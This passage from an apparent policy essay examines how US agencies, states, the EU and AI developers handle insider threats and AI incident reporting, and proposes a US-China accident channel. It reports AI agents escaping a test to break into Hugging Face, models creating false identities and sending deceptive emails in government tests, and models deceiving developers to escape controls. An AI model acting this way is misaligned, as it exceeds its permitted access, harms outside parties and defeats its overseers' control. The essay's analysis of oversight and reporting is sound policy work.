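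The Force's remit therefore includes both kinds of threat, but its chairman tends to present internal threats as external ones. After the FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, Clayton said the case showed why winning the AI race was a matter of national security (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). The case is better evidence that companies should check their conference rooms for recorders, since getting further ahead makes a company no harder to bug and gives others more reason to listen to its meetings.

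### Decisions since October

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the memo behind it lists foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The last group could include a developer that lied about an accident. The task force will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures, which might give developers a reason to invest in internal controls before anything goes wrong. But the memo's stated aim is to protect American leadership in AI.

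On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against Chinese companies that use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The same week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

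The government has announced no comparable rule on accidents inside developers. This is partly because export controls and criminal law already existed, whereas a duty to report a model's misbehaviour to federal officials would need a new system and probably a new law. Stan reports that the Force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. She has helped draft two bipartisan proposals for federal oversight: the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions, and the later FRONTIER Act. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the Force's recommendations will arrive soon after members more inclined to pass such laws take office.

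### Who has to report an accident, and how quickly

The Force's most concrete project against internal threats is incident reporting. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks at AI companies. Clayton has said reporting might become mandatory, according to MeriTalk. For now, the main legal duties come from states and the European Union.

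Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a developer that discovers an event must decide whether it meets the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". If it does, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services what happened and when, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

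| Rules | What a developer must report | How soon | To whom | Internal use and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from tampered or stolen weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another authority in an emergency | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use |
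| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Large developers publish similar plans |
| EU code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model that copies itself out; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | The European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Developers vet staff who can reach unreleased weights and contain models that might copy themselves out |
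| US federal proposal | Breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards | Undecided | The system Michael is to build | Undecided |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents. Of the four, the code is the most specific about insiders. California has stricter requirements on internal use. Large developers must assess the risk from models that the public cannot use, while the EU's rules may not cover a model that never leaves the company at all. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315, and a developer that operates nationally would have to meet the shortest deadline.

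California's definition leaves out most of what happened in 2026. The false murder tip and the visa applications injured nobody and created no catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either side of both conditions. The law also excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but that exclusion probably would not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. The case is simpler under the EU code, because a cyberattack by a model is a serious breach that a company must report within five days.

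More strangely, California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only when it hurts someone or leads to a catastrophic harm, and by then the state can do little about it. An intelligence service that stole the weights of an unreleased model would probably keep the theft secret and hurt nobody for months. The law also would not have required OpenAI to report the recorder in its conference room.

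The federal proposal has the opposite fault if officials take it literally, because people constantly try to bypass the safeguards of popular chatbots. If a developer received a billion messages a day and one in 100,000 was such an attempt, it would have to report 10,000 attempts a day, and officials would probably miss the one that mattered. A more useful rule would cover successful attempts that give access to dangerous abilities, as well as any unauthorised entry into someone else's system, however small the damage.

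Short reporting deadlines would help less than they appear to, because they run from when the developer discovers the incident or concludes that one has occurred. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip, so a 24-hour deadline would not have started until the 73rd day. Such a rule also gives careless companies a small advantage, since a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. A law could correct this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents, keep the logs and search them at set intervals.

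The federal government could also weaken reporting. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If a final version overrode the state reporting rules before a federal duty existed, no US authority could hold developers accountable for failing to report.

### What each side should do

The state and the developer have different powers, information and reaction times, and these suggest a rough division of work.

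| Task | Who should lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Find foreign agents and investigate their contacts | The state | It has intelligence files and can obtain warrants |
| Negotiate with rival countries and control chip exports | The state | A company cannot make a treaty or enforce a border |
| Help defend against the most capable attackers | The state, working with the developer | Intelligence services know of methods and flaws that companies do not |
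| Limit what staff and AI agents can reach | The developer | It knows which access each job needs |
| Watch internal use and stop a training run | The developer, with the state as a backup | A run can do harm within minutes |
| Check how the company's leaders use its models | Independent directors and outside evaluators, with rights set by law | Neither the leaders nor officials should control the check |

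Government agencies and developers would each have to improve at their own part. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The developers' failures to watch their own agents that summer were at least as serious.

The state cannot take over the daily work of handling a developer's internal problems, even when a foreign country might be involved. An FBI agent does not know whether an engineer needs access to a particular repository, and by the time a federal office has read a report, thousands of AI agents may have finished their tasks. A developer that tried to do the state's work would have to investigate its employees' relatives and politics without warrants, and would probably do it badly.

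The recorder at OpenAI tests this division of work, because an insider allegedly planted it and a foreign state may or may not have been interested. The division worked well in the middle of the case, when the company and the authorities each did what the other could not easily have done. OpenAI's staff could find the device because they had the cameras and knew which rooms the engineer was allowed to enter. The authorities could arrest him and examine his computer, where prosecutors say they found recordings of meetings.

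The division of work between the state and the developer worked less well at the beginning. OpenAI could not be expected to know about the Saudi approaches that prosecutors describe unless the engineer reported them. If an American agency knew, warning OpenAI might have exposed the agency's source and might have led OpenAI to fire an innocent man. It is not public whether any agency knew before September. Because the state has the information and the developer makes the decision, there needs to be a rule about when one must tell the other.

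The nine days between the discovery of the recorder and the arrest presented a harder choice. While the suspect could still enter the building, investigators might have learned more about him, but he might also have copied something else. The company mainly wants to end the danger, whereas an investigator may want to keep watching the suspect. A sensible default would be for the developer to cut off a suspect's access at once unless the FBI asks for a delay in writing, sets a time limit, and names an official who takes responsibility for the risk.

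The recordings also included a meeting with a foreign government, which had an obvious interest in being told. As the host, OpenAI might seem to owe that government a warning, but the State Department might want to give the warning itself, and prosecutors might want to delay it. Other developers needed to know how the device was hidden in case someone had planted one in their offices. These questions are easier to settle in an agreement before an incident than by phone afterward.

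### When the government is the danger

A government that protects developers gets access to their most powerful technology, so it can also misuse that technology. The argument about AI-enabled coups applies here, because a head of state who already commands the armed forces would also share some of the developer's exclusive access.

The federal review shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed leading companies three days later, but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that firms including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details before the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies submit models when they are nearly ready to launch and hold them in high-security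 environments during the review. Access is logged, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of the models.

That last condition is one of the few federal measures that would restrict internal use, but it comes late, since a company may have used the model for months before submitting it. It would also disrupt work at a developer whose models write most of its code, because the developer would lose its best coding model for up to 30 days. And it could make officials the main users of a model that the NSA had singled out for its skill at hacking, so those officials would need the same logs and outside checks as the developer's staff.

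Government testers can also have accidents. According to Nolan, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July. The models created false identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off important safeguards. Any law on incident reporting should therefore apply to government laboratories too.

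Secret standards are a separate problem. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the conditions for review. The government could reasonably keep the test questions classified, because a published hacking test would help people train models to hide what they can do. But it could still publish who must submit a model, who decides, how long the review may take and how to appeal. Smaller companies do not know how to get official approval and worry that customers will prefer models that have it. Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, appear to be outside the framework.

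The reviews are officially voluntary, but developers have reason to doubt that they can refuse. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of similar treatment has turned the reviews into a licence that Congress never authorised. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael later promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate.

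The Center for American Progress is a liberal organisation and a regular opponent of Trump, and its most serious examples are hypothetical. In one, the administration secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. In another, the president delays a company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, has also called the arrangement "de facto licensing", so the complaint does not depend on party loyalty. Companies have good reason to avoid annoying an official who can stop their sales without publicly explaining why.

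Export controls are also a poor tool for most internal threats. They limit which foreigners can use a model, so they can stop a release and lock out foreign employees. They do not prevent an American chief executive from misusing the model or require the company to isolate its tests, and a developer that kept a dangerous model for its American staff might comply fully.

Defenders of the administration can reply that somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and that elected leaders, whom voters can replace, have a better claim to do so than company executives. The people whose computers an agent attacks have no say in who runs OpenAI, for example. Clayton has said that Americans expect federal officials to act as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily,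 and that another administration might have done the same to Anthropic.

This reply is strong against developers who want to be left alone but much weaker as a defence of unpublished rules, because voters cannot judge decisions they do not know about. An election also gives a president only the powers that the constitution and Congress allow him, and legitimate power has to follow established rules as well as rest on consent. The argument therefore supports a law passed by Congress more than it supports an official's threat. Such a law could let the executive stop a dangerous release immediately, provided that it gave reasons, that the developer could go to court, and that the restriction ended after a fixed period unless Congress extended it. Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this work so that the public can see and question it.

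### Washington and Beijing plan for accidents

The United States has also begun to discuss accidents at AI companies with China, the country it most fears losing the AI race to. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), although their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a dialogue had begun. It would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them (Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

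Rivals have cooperated on accidents before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, though each still regarded the other as its main enemy, agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both preferred admitting an embarrassing incident to risking a war that started by mistake.

AI agents create a similar danger. If a swarm like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, China would have seen a skilled attack from American computers. It might have blamed the US government and retaliated. A quick warning from the US that the agents had escaped from a test, with details to help China stop them, could have prevented that. Sending it would be uncomfortable, since it would reveal what an American model could do and how badly its developer had contained it. A government could also pass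 off a deliberate attack as an accident. The channel will therefore be more useful if the two countries have already agreed what evidence should accompany a warning.

They have not said whether they have. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither who staffs the channel nor what happens after an alert is public. Political support for cooperation is also mixed. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The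 new American limits on chips also took effect that day, and China has threatened countermeasures.

A dispute over chips need not end the talks, because each country would still want to know whether an attack was an accident. Sharing test methods may be harder to sustain, since a method that reveals a model's weaknesses can also help a rival improve its own model. The two governments could start by sharing how agents escape from tests, which would clearly benefit both and has little commercial value.

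The channel also depends on companies that neither president controls day to day. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during those nine days.
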